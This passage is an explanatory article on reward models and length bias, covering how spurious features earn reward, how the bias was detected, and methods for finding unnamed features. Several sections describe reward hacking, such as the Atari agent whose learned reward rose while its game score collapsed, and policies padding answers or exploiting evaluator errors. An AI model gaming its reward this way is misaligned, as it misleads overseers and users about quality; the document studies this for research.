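# Length bias as a model for finding hidden spurious features in reward models

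## Reward models, spurious features and length bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on judgements made by people or by another language model. They then use its scores to train their language model or to choose among several of its responses. They rely on judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better.

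Reward model scores contain errors, some of them systematic. A *spurious feature* is a property of a response that raises or lowers its reward without making the response better or worse. The best-known is length. Many reward models score a longer response higher than a shorter one of the same quality, which is called length bias. Researchers documented this bias early and have since found other spurious features, including agreement with the user's stated opinion (sycophancy), formatting and a confident tone. Nobody knows how many more there are. Length is a useful test case for finding them because researchers know it is there and have several ways of detecting it. They can ask which of those methods would have worked on a feature no one had thought to measure.

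### Training on comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then sample two responses from it to each prompt, and people mark the better one. The reward model is often a copy of that language model with one extra layer on top, which turns its final internal state into a number.

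A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to one prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of people would choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each one. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the correction to the network is larger when the annotator chose B.

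Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 2 and 1 mean the same as −5 and −6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, small by present standards, for *Helping or Herding?* (2023). These models matched held-out human choices between summaries or chat replies in only about 66 to 71% of pairs.

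### How length comes to earn reward

Length bias can arise even if no annotator prefers long answers. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one long and one short answer to the same question, and the long answer is more accurate in 800 of them. The annotators ignore length and pick the more accurate answer nine times out of ten. The long answer then wins 740 comparisons, 720 where it is more accurate and 20 where it is not.

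A reward model that could recognise accuracy perfectly would do fine on this. The best fit gives 2.2 points for being the more accurate answer and nothing for being the longer one. But accuracy is hard to recognise and length is easy. Suppose the model identifies the more accurate answer correctly in only three pairs out of four. Sorted by its reading, the data look like this:

| The model's reading | Pairs | Long answer wins | Share |
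|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer seems more accurate | 650 | 545 | 84% |
| Short answer seems more accurate | 350 | 195 | 56% |

Even when the short answer seems more accurate, the long one wins more than half the time, because the reading of accuracy is often wrong and long answers are usually the accurate ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these numbers gives an answer 0.71 points for seeming more accurate and 0.94 for being longer. If two answers are equally accurate, and seem so, but differ in length, the model predicts that people will choose the longer one 72% of the time, whereas the annotators who produced the data would have split evenly.

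Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this kind of learning mathematically and find two channels. In mean bias, the preferred responses have more of the feature on average, as with the 740 wins. In correlation leakage, the feature varies together with something that matters and picks up part of the weight that thing should get. Either is "generically" enough to leave some weight on the spurious feature. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs are drawn from, so more pairs of the same kind do not help, and even with ten million the weight on length would still be 0.94.

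However, both conditions hold in the invented data even for a perfect judge of accuracy, and in that case the two effects cancel exactly. The bias comes from the correlation combined with the model's poor estimates of accuracy. The proof covers only a simplified (log-linear) policy, but Moya and colleagues' experiments with neural networks and large language models point the same way.

Real annotators may also prefer long or formal answers, which adds to the effect. The data can't show whether this preference is an error, because that depends on what the developer wanted. A longer answer is also sometimes better because it contains more, so the definition of length bias holds quality fixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same idea by calling a feature spurious if the true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and all the other features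 are given.

### Why the data do not settle the reward

Add 5 points to every response to one particular prompt and no predicted preference changes. This freedom is harmless for training, since, as Rafailov and colleagues show, reward functions that differ only by an amount per prompt lead to the same optimal policy. (It does matter to anyone who compares scores across models. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term that pulls scores towards zero before they could take a median over several reward models.)

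Confounded features are a worse problem. Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the answer with a worked example is also the longer one. A reward model that gives one point for the example and none for length will predict the same choices as one that gives one point for length and none for the example, or one that gives half a point for each. All three have the same loss on the training data and the same accuracy on held-out data from the same source. They differ only on responses that the dataset lacks, such as a long answer without an example.

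Eisenstein and colleagues saw something close to this with real models. For each task, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The standard deviation of held-out accuracy on human preference data was below one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 candidate responses was best. Near-ties could explain some of this disagreement, but not why a model's top choice got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that didn't. This suggests that models from the same pretraining run share errors.

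*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a starker case from reinforcement learning outside language. The researchers learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons, with all the information needed for the true reward available. Test accuracy was high, but policies trained on the learned reward scored very poorly on the true reward. They still scored higher under the learned reward than policies trained on the true one.

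### From scores to behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares reward models by using each to pick from 8 responses of a fixed language model. A larger N moves the output further from what the language model would normally write. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N−1)/N, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites from earlier theory. The bound is 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64.

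Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of *policy*. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives to response y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for the prompt x sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the full proof, which is short. For any policy, the objective equals a constant minus β times that policy's KL divergence from π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so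 π* is the unique best policy. The formula long predates language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

A small β makes this factor very large. If the reference policy writes the short version of an answer ten times as often as the long one, then with β = 1 the 0.94 points for length multiply the odds of the long version over the short one by 2.6, and the short version still leads by about four to one. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 12,000, and the long version leads by roughly 1,200 to one. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Doubling the scores doesn't change their ranking, so two reward models can agree on the better response in every pair and still produce different policies, as Lamparth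 and colleagues stress.

Computing π* exactly is impractical because Z(x) sums over every possible response, so reinforcement learning approximates π* instead. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The resulting policy still defines an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. This reward can also depend on length.

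Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward rather than by doing what the designers intended. In an early demonstration from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. Language models show milder forms, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute to strong optimisation that pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

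Best-of-N has the same weakness. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many responses is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. True quality typically rises with N at first and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. This also allows it to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that the typical pattern is inevitable.

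### Where an examiner looks, and where the policy goes

The *audit distribution* is the set of prompts and responses someone uses to examine a reward model, such as a benchmark or held-out preference data. It stays the same even if the language model's responses later change.

The *policy-induced distribution* is the distribution of responses that a language model produces after it has been optimised against the reward. It depends on the reward model, the reference policy and the strength of the optimisation, so it does not exist until someone has run that optimisation.

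A feature can be rare in a model's unoptimised responses and common in those selected by a reward model. Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain some odd phrase, and the reward model scores those responses above all others. An auditor who samples from the unoptimised model sees the phrase in one response in fifty, but best-of-8 returns it 15% of the time and best-of-64 returns it 73% of the time. This requires no intent, since, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on the evaluator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning widens the gap as it proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that is fitted to the starting policy's responses and must then score a policy that drifts steadily away from them. Eisenstein and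 colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank responses after reinforcement learning than before. Lamparth and colleagues proved that audit scores alone cannot certify that a bias has been removed.

### Testing a named feature and finding an unnamed one

Someone who suspects that a reward model has a length bias can test for it, because words are easy to count and the model's scores can be compared for two answers that differ in little besides length. These tests don't work for a feature that nobody has identified, because there is nothing yet to count or vary.

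Much of the technical work takes on the easier task of handling spurious features that are already known. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's reliance on a spurious feature with pairs of equally good responses, which it makes by applying a known transformation to that feature. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* argues against probing such problems one at a time and treats verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as instances of one phenomenon.

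Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, set out the theoretical requirements for each task. If the spurious attribute is known and varies enough in the data, a method can in principle separate the properties that depend on it from those that do not. Their experiments cover only this case. If the attribute is unknown, they need several annotators whose judgements rest on different properties, and they recover only what all the annotators have in common. They must also assume that no spurious property influences every annotator, which may well be false of real annotators. If one did, the annotators' preferences could not distinguish it from a real component of quality. Length could be close to such a property, but people could still object to it because they already believed on other grounds that padding does not improve an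 answer, and because they could count the words.

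## How length bias was found, and why it was found early

OpenAI researchers suspected that length could influence summary quality before they trained their reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how they taught a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of summaries. To reduce the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

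The trained models learned to write longer summaries anyway. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero predicts what people would choose if the two summaries were equally long. After this correction, preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 points, though people would still choose those of the largest model (6.7 billion parameters) about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate example summaries.

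They also tested the reward model directly. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited.

| Effect of the edit on length | Reward model prefers the edit | People prefer the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The bias appears only when the edits are split by length, and the bottom row alone looks like near-agreement. A simple correlation would have been weaker evidence. On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, the rule "longer wins" matched people's choices 56.9% of the time and the reward model's 60.3%. On pairs from a smaller model, it matched both about 54% of the time.

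The same handmade tests revealed other odd preferences. For posts from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice, a smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end about two-thirds of the time. The larger model did so only a quarter of the time, but it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Both additions make the text longer, so length may explain part of these results.

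### From complaints to measurements

The problem was visible to users by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI described the model as often "excessively verbose" and blamed over-optimisation and trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. AIwire (2022) repeated this explanation in December. Researchers had also noticed their own models' answers getting longer, but Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Long Way to Go* that earlier papers had largely dismissed this as an artefact of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

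Two papers from October 2023, theirs and one from Fudan University, looked at the reward model instead. In the Fudan paper, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of a chat model with a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and plotted reward against length. They call the correlation strong, but the coefficients in their appendix, from evaluation data, are only 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for three base models. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in reward that is linearly associated with length, 3% to 15%.

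Length bias can have a large effect even when the correlation is modest. After reinforcement learning, responses were 34% longer for the model built on Alpaca, which had the weakest of the three correlations, but only 2% longer for the model built on BLOOMZ, which had the strongest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to judge a bias's severity by its correlation on a fixed set of responses. The strength of the optimisation also matters. When Shen and colleagues trained a summariser without the KL penalty, its average output length was 220 instead of 51, and its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge was 42% instead of 58%.

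### Comparing responses of equal length

Average reward can rise because responses get better or because they get longer. Stratification separates these two causes by sorting responses into length bands and comparing average reward only within each band. In an invented example, a reward model scores 100 responses from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it.

| Length in tokens | Responses before | Mean reward before | Responses after | Mean reward after |
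|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 to 200 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Over 200 | 10 | 2.0 | 60 | 2.1 |

A developer who looked only at averages would report that reward improved by 1.1 points, from 0.5 to 1.6. But among responses of similar length, the improvement is 0.1. The other 1.0 comes from having fifty fewer responses in the shortest band and fifty more in the longest.

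Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into length bands of 20 tokens. They averaged the gains within the bands, giving more weight to bands with more responses, and divided the result by the total gain. They used three sets of preference data: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue in which a language model was told to write both the good and the bad replies).

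| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. That figure is based on little data because the responses before and after training barely overlapped in length, so few length bands contained both. Stack had the same problem. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The remaining shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. The researchers suggest that Stack came out better partly because its responses were already near the maximum length when training began, so the policy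 had little room to lengthen them.

The reward models relied on length more than the data seem to warrant. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet reward and length correlated at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several rounds of training and found that the reward models scored the two responses about equally in most pairs. The models' confident predictions tended to favour the longer response, and the great majority of their confident mistakes did too.

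Checking the preference data would not always have revealed the length bias. When the researchers resampled the training pairs so that neither longer nor shorter responses had an advantage, the correlation between length and reward fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The reward model trained on the balanced RLCD data still preferred longer responses, even though someone inspecting that data would have found no preference for length.

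### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The reward peaks at 1 when the response y is exactly L tokens long, where L is between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. Language models acting as annotators then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Win rate over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
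|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The annotating models may also prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the length-only reward's win rate. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of 8 samples was even longer than the responses from the policy trained on length, yet it won only about half the time. Without the KL penalty, the length-only reward's win rate also fell, from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetition and other easy ways of filling space, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If so, even a reward for length alone can improve the content, and a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise quality.

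### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length was also distorting public rankings of language models. AlpacaEval ranks models using an LLM judge, a version of GPT-4 that compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers and picks the better answer to each. The benchmark's designers did not control for length at first because people showed similar biases in the data the designers had analysed, but a leaderboard gives developers a reason to exploit such a bias.

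*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one sentence in the prompt is enough to change a model's score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

Their correction extends the regression of 2020. It predicts the judge's choice as

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

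where logistic is the function that turns a gap in reward into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the fitted weight on length. The function tanh levels off, so a response gains little from extra length once it is already much longer. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Dropping the middle term gives the predicted win rate at equal length.

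After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompt changes. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the p-value for this improvement is 0.07, so it could be chance. One older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places. The models that lost the most were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits the hypothesis that their developers had been exploiting the bias.

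Dubois and colleagues also tried stratification, averaging the win rates for responses longer and shorter than the baseline's. It raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.94 to 0.95, and it was easy to cheat. They cut a model's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The few good answers then counted for far too much. Cutting the answers raised the stratified score by 40.8 points and the regression's score by 8.5.

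### What a correlation with length cannot show

In the invented example above, the fifty additional long responses might be padded, or each might include a useful explanation that the short ones lacked. The table would look the same either way. If the responses do include useful explanations, comparing within length bands discards a real improvement.

Stiennon and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary only 5.54, but the three sentences were also about 50% longer. According to a regression, the three sentences would score 5.68 at equal length, so length would account for four fifths of the gap. When the researchers then looked at the individual judgements, they found that labellers had preferred the three sentences by 3 points or more in 20 of 143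 comparisons. In 13 of these 20, the reference summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it added information that the article didn't contain. Excluding the 20 cases would raise the relative score of the reference summaries by about 0.5 points, which is most of the gap. Most of the gap could therefore be explained either by length or by these errors in the reference summaries. Both explanations could be partly right, because leaving out a key point makes a summary shorter.

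Statistical corrections have to assume that this problem is absent. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the bias as the average reward of responses of similar length and subtracts it. This recovers the true reward only if responses of different lengths are equally good on average, which the paper states as an assumption. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better, the paper's main method raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The assumption is therefore useful on that benchmark, but this doesn't show that it is true elsewhere.

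The edit test from 2020 is better evidence of an error. People and the reward model judged the same edits, so people had the same reason as the model to reject a shorter version that had lost something useful. The reward model accepted the shortening edits about 10 percentage points less often than people did. But an edit can change the wording and content along with the length, and the test can only find biases that the human judges don't share.

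### Why length was easy to find

None of these papers addresses why researchers found length before other spurious features. Seven properties of length may explain it, but this is an inference from a single case, which can't show which properties mattered most.

A program can count tokens exactly. Many other features need a classifier, and its mistakes dilute the measured effect. Suppose a feature adds exactly 1 point of reward, and a classifier is right 80% of the time, both when a response has the feature and when it doesn't. If half of all responses have the feature, those the classifier flags will score only 0.6 points more on average than the rest. If 5% have it, the difference is 0.16, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms.

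Every response has a length, so each of the 4,000 outputs that Shen and colleagues plotted provided evidence about its relationship to reward. A feature found in 1% of responses would have given them 40 examples. Lengths also vary widely. Average answer length differs more than fivefold among the models that Dubois and colleagues list. For a given number of responses, doubling the spread of a feature halves the uncertainty about its effect on reward. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' method requires a measurable characteristic with plenty of responses near each value.

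In the helpfulness data, longer responses mostly got higher rewards, so pooling many prompts strengthened the signal. Length doesn't always raise the reward, though. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on harmlessness comparisons and found a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless. Some newer reward models also penalise length. Opposite effects can cancel when the data are pooled, which may be one reason for the weaker correlations in the paper by Shen and colleagues, whose data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Another possible reason is that Singhal and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts.

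Optimisation makes the bias visible. WebGPT answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, which anyone would notice after reading a few from before and after, even without access to the reward model. Users notice too, because they have to read the extra text, and some pay for it by the token.

Researchers were also already suspicious of length. Summaries are meant to be short, so a team working on summarisation had an obvious reason to control for it. Even with these advantages, three years passed between the edit test and the two papers of October 2023.

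### Four other features on the same checklist

Most other features have fewer of these properties. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| | Bold text | Flattery | Expressed confidence | Resemblance to one model's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable without a classifier | Yes | No | Roughly | No |
| Present in every response | No | No | Nearly | Yes, to some degree |
| Varies widely | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Only if several models wrote the responses |
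| Pushes mostly one way | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably, for a given reward model |
| Visibly increases | Yes | If extreme | Hardly | Hardly |
| Users see it and pay for it | See it only | If extreme | Rarely | Rarely |
| Suspected early | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes, in LLM judges |

Bold text is the most like length. Raw text usually marks it with pairs of asterisks, which a program can count, and readers see it immediately. But many responses contain no bold text, and it does users almost no harm. Some published work supports treating it the same way as length. Huang and colleagues report that their correction also works for markdown features, the plain-text codes for bold type, lists and headings. Dubois and colleagues say that their regression could include terms for other biases, and mention lists as one.

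Detecting flattery takes a reader or a classifier, and many prompts, such as a request to convert miles to kilometres, rarely elicit it. If the share of responses with unearned praise rose from 3% to 6%, hardly anyone would notice, because each compliment could pass for ordinary politeness. People were wary of flattery long before language models existed, so they are more likely to look for it. But an LLM judge used to detect flattery may also be susceptible to it, as may the annotators.

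Counting words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" gives a rough measure of expressed confidence, but it misses confident statements that use no such words, such as "The bridge opened in 1932". Quality is also hard to hold fixed, because whether confidence is a fault depends on whether the claim is true. Confident answers may also be right more often, so a researcher has to check the facts in each response to separate the bias from a legitimate preference. Most users can't do this, so an increase in misplaced confidence would produce few complaints.

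Resemblance to a particular model's style is even harder to find, because someone has to think of the model before they can measure the resemblance. If one model wrote all the responses, the resemblance would hardly vary, and correlating it with reward would reveal little. Researchers usually know which model wrote each response, and Dubois and colleagues used this to look for judges that favour their own answers. Against a fixed GPT-4 baseline, Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged itself. However, Mistral Large also scored the three other models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 did, so self-preference probably explains only part of the 13-point gap between its score for itself and GPT-4's score for it. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

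This check relies on knowing the source of each response. It wouldn't reveal that a policy had picked up another model's phrasing during training, because every response would still be labeled as the policy's own.

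## Searching preference data for other correlated features

The tests for length all began with a feature that researchers already suspected. Researchers can also measure dozens of features in a preference dataset at once, then look for those that predict people's choices or a reward model's mistakes.

### Eighty-four features in two datasets

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used language models and other classifiers to rate every response in two datasets on 84 features. Of these, 28 concern emotion, 23 are dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as asking or thanking), 16 are behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer, and 9 measure length and complexity. The other 8 cover politeness, sycophancy and how far the model presents itself as human. The researchers also used the datasets' existing metadata on users, conversations and responses.

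One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, and 21 language models wrote the opening responses in its conversations. The other, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, and a single model wrote all the responses.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the same small reward model (1 billion parameters) on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from 5. This let them measure *counterfactual memorisation*, the difference that training on a particular pair makes to predicting it:

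memorisation = average P(human choice) with the pair in training − average P(human choice) without it

Suppose a user preferred a one-word answer to a full paragraph. The 20 models that trained on this pair give her choice an average probability of 0.9, and the other 5 give it 0.3, so the score is the difference, 0.6. The 5 models were wrong because the rule they had learned from other pairs favours the paragraph, while the 20 had learned this pair as an exception. Pairs with high scores may therefore reveal a reward model's general rules, including rules nobody has named. A score near zero is ambiguous because both groups of models may predict the choice well or both may predict it badly, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

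They then trained a small neural network to predict these quantities from the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses. They divided its predictions among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

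In an invented example with two features, the network, given no information about a pair, predicts a 70% chance that a reward model gets it right. The prediction rises to 80% given only the lengths of the responses, 85% given only which models wrote them, and 90% given both. Length adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5 points. The source of the responses adds 15 or 10 points, which averages to 12.5. The two values add up to the full rise of 20 points. With 84 features, there are too many orders to try, so the software approximates the average.

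These values explain the network's predictions, not the reward model's internal calculation. They also depend on which features are on the list. If the researcher in the example had no record of the source, length would get 10 points instead of 7.5, because the method would attribute some of the source's effect to length.

The network explained the following shares of the variation between pairs:

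| Quantity predicted | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the human choice, pair in training | 56% | 63% |
| Probability of the human choice, pair not in training | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation (the difference) | 39% | 33% |

The figures include the contribution of the recorded facts about users and models. They concern how well the reward models predict choices, not how much reward the models give. The unexplained part could come from features missing from the list or from noise, since each average for pairs outside training is taken over only 5 models.

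As expected from length bias, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs where people had chosen the shorter or simpler response, and they had to memorise these cases. They also had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. The sycophancy features added little. The reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs where only the chosen response adopted the user's framing uncritically, the opposite of what would happen if they rewarded sycophancy.

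### Shortcuts from the way the data were collected

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each response. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they could only have picked up the source from the writing. The reward models favoured some language models' responses over others, mostly in line with people's preferences. When people rejected a response from a language model they usually preferred, the reward models were much less accurate, unless they had trained on that pair.

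This resembles how length comes to earn reward. Some models write better answers than others, and their style may be easier to detect than the quality of a particular answer. But a reward model that detected quality would also score the better models' answers higher, and be wrong when a user rejected a good answer for personal reasons. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations. Separating the two explanations would require comparing good and bad answers written in the same style.

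COMMUNITY has only one source model, so this shortcut isn't available. There, the reward models did badly on unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found that these users didn't differ from others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. They conclude that the reward models had memorised the wave, as reflected in these users' prompts and preferences. This is plausible, but the overlap between the two groups makes it hard to rule out an effect of education. The wave is also a property of the user, so it can't favour one response over another by itself and can only change which kinds of response the model rewards.

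### Letting a language model propose the features

A handmade list of features contains only what its makers thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write the list instead. The model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", each with a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and UNMASK then removes near-duplicate patterns.

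The next step is to test whether each pattern predicts the label. The odds ratio compares the odds that a response was chosen if it contains the pattern with the odds if it doesn't. In one set of mathematics problems, about half of the responses containing "step by step" were chosen, which is odds of about 1 to 1. The odds ratio was 3.75, which implies that about 21% of the responses without the phrase were chosen, or odds of about 0.27 to 1.

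Testing hundreds of patterns will turn up some correlations by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 irrelevant patterns would yield about five false discoveries. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns it accepts. They also retest each accepted pattern on data they had set aside, and require an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests.

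They ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse responses to the same prompts.

| Subset | Patterns that passed | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen responses | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen responses | 22.7 |
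| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen responses | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected responses | 2.0 |
| Precise IF (following exact instructions) | 0 of 95 | | | |

The paper's main text gives an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its detailed results show that this figure applies to refusals of prompts about personal information. Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5. The exact size of the larger figure means little because every response with that pattern was apparently chosen. That would make the odds ratio infinite, so the finite number probably reflects a standard correction for empty cells.

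This run examined the benchmark's labels and did not use a reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava present the results as a rediscovery of known reward-model biases, but the length results show the opposite of the known bias. Long responses in Focus and Ties are more often rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would lose points there. The refusals may not be spurious, because refusing is often the right answer to an unsafe request. In Ties, responses that name the school houses in Harry Potter are more likely to be chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.6, which the researchers attribute to noise from particular topics.

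The search found nothing for Precise IF, either because no surface feature of the responses predicts the label or because the predictive patterns can't be expressed in a single line of code. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Another experiment, on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity called CivilComments, gives a better idea of how much such a search misses, because researchers already knew that toxicity in this dataset correlates with mentions of eight demographic groups. The ten patterns that UNMASK selected covered six of the groups and missed men and women. A simpler search for the ten most predictive single words found only insults.

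### Correlations that a model does not learn

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether trained models used the patterns in their data. They used MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The search selected ten patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. For each pattern, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove it without changing the correct answer, then measured whether the trained models' predictions changed.

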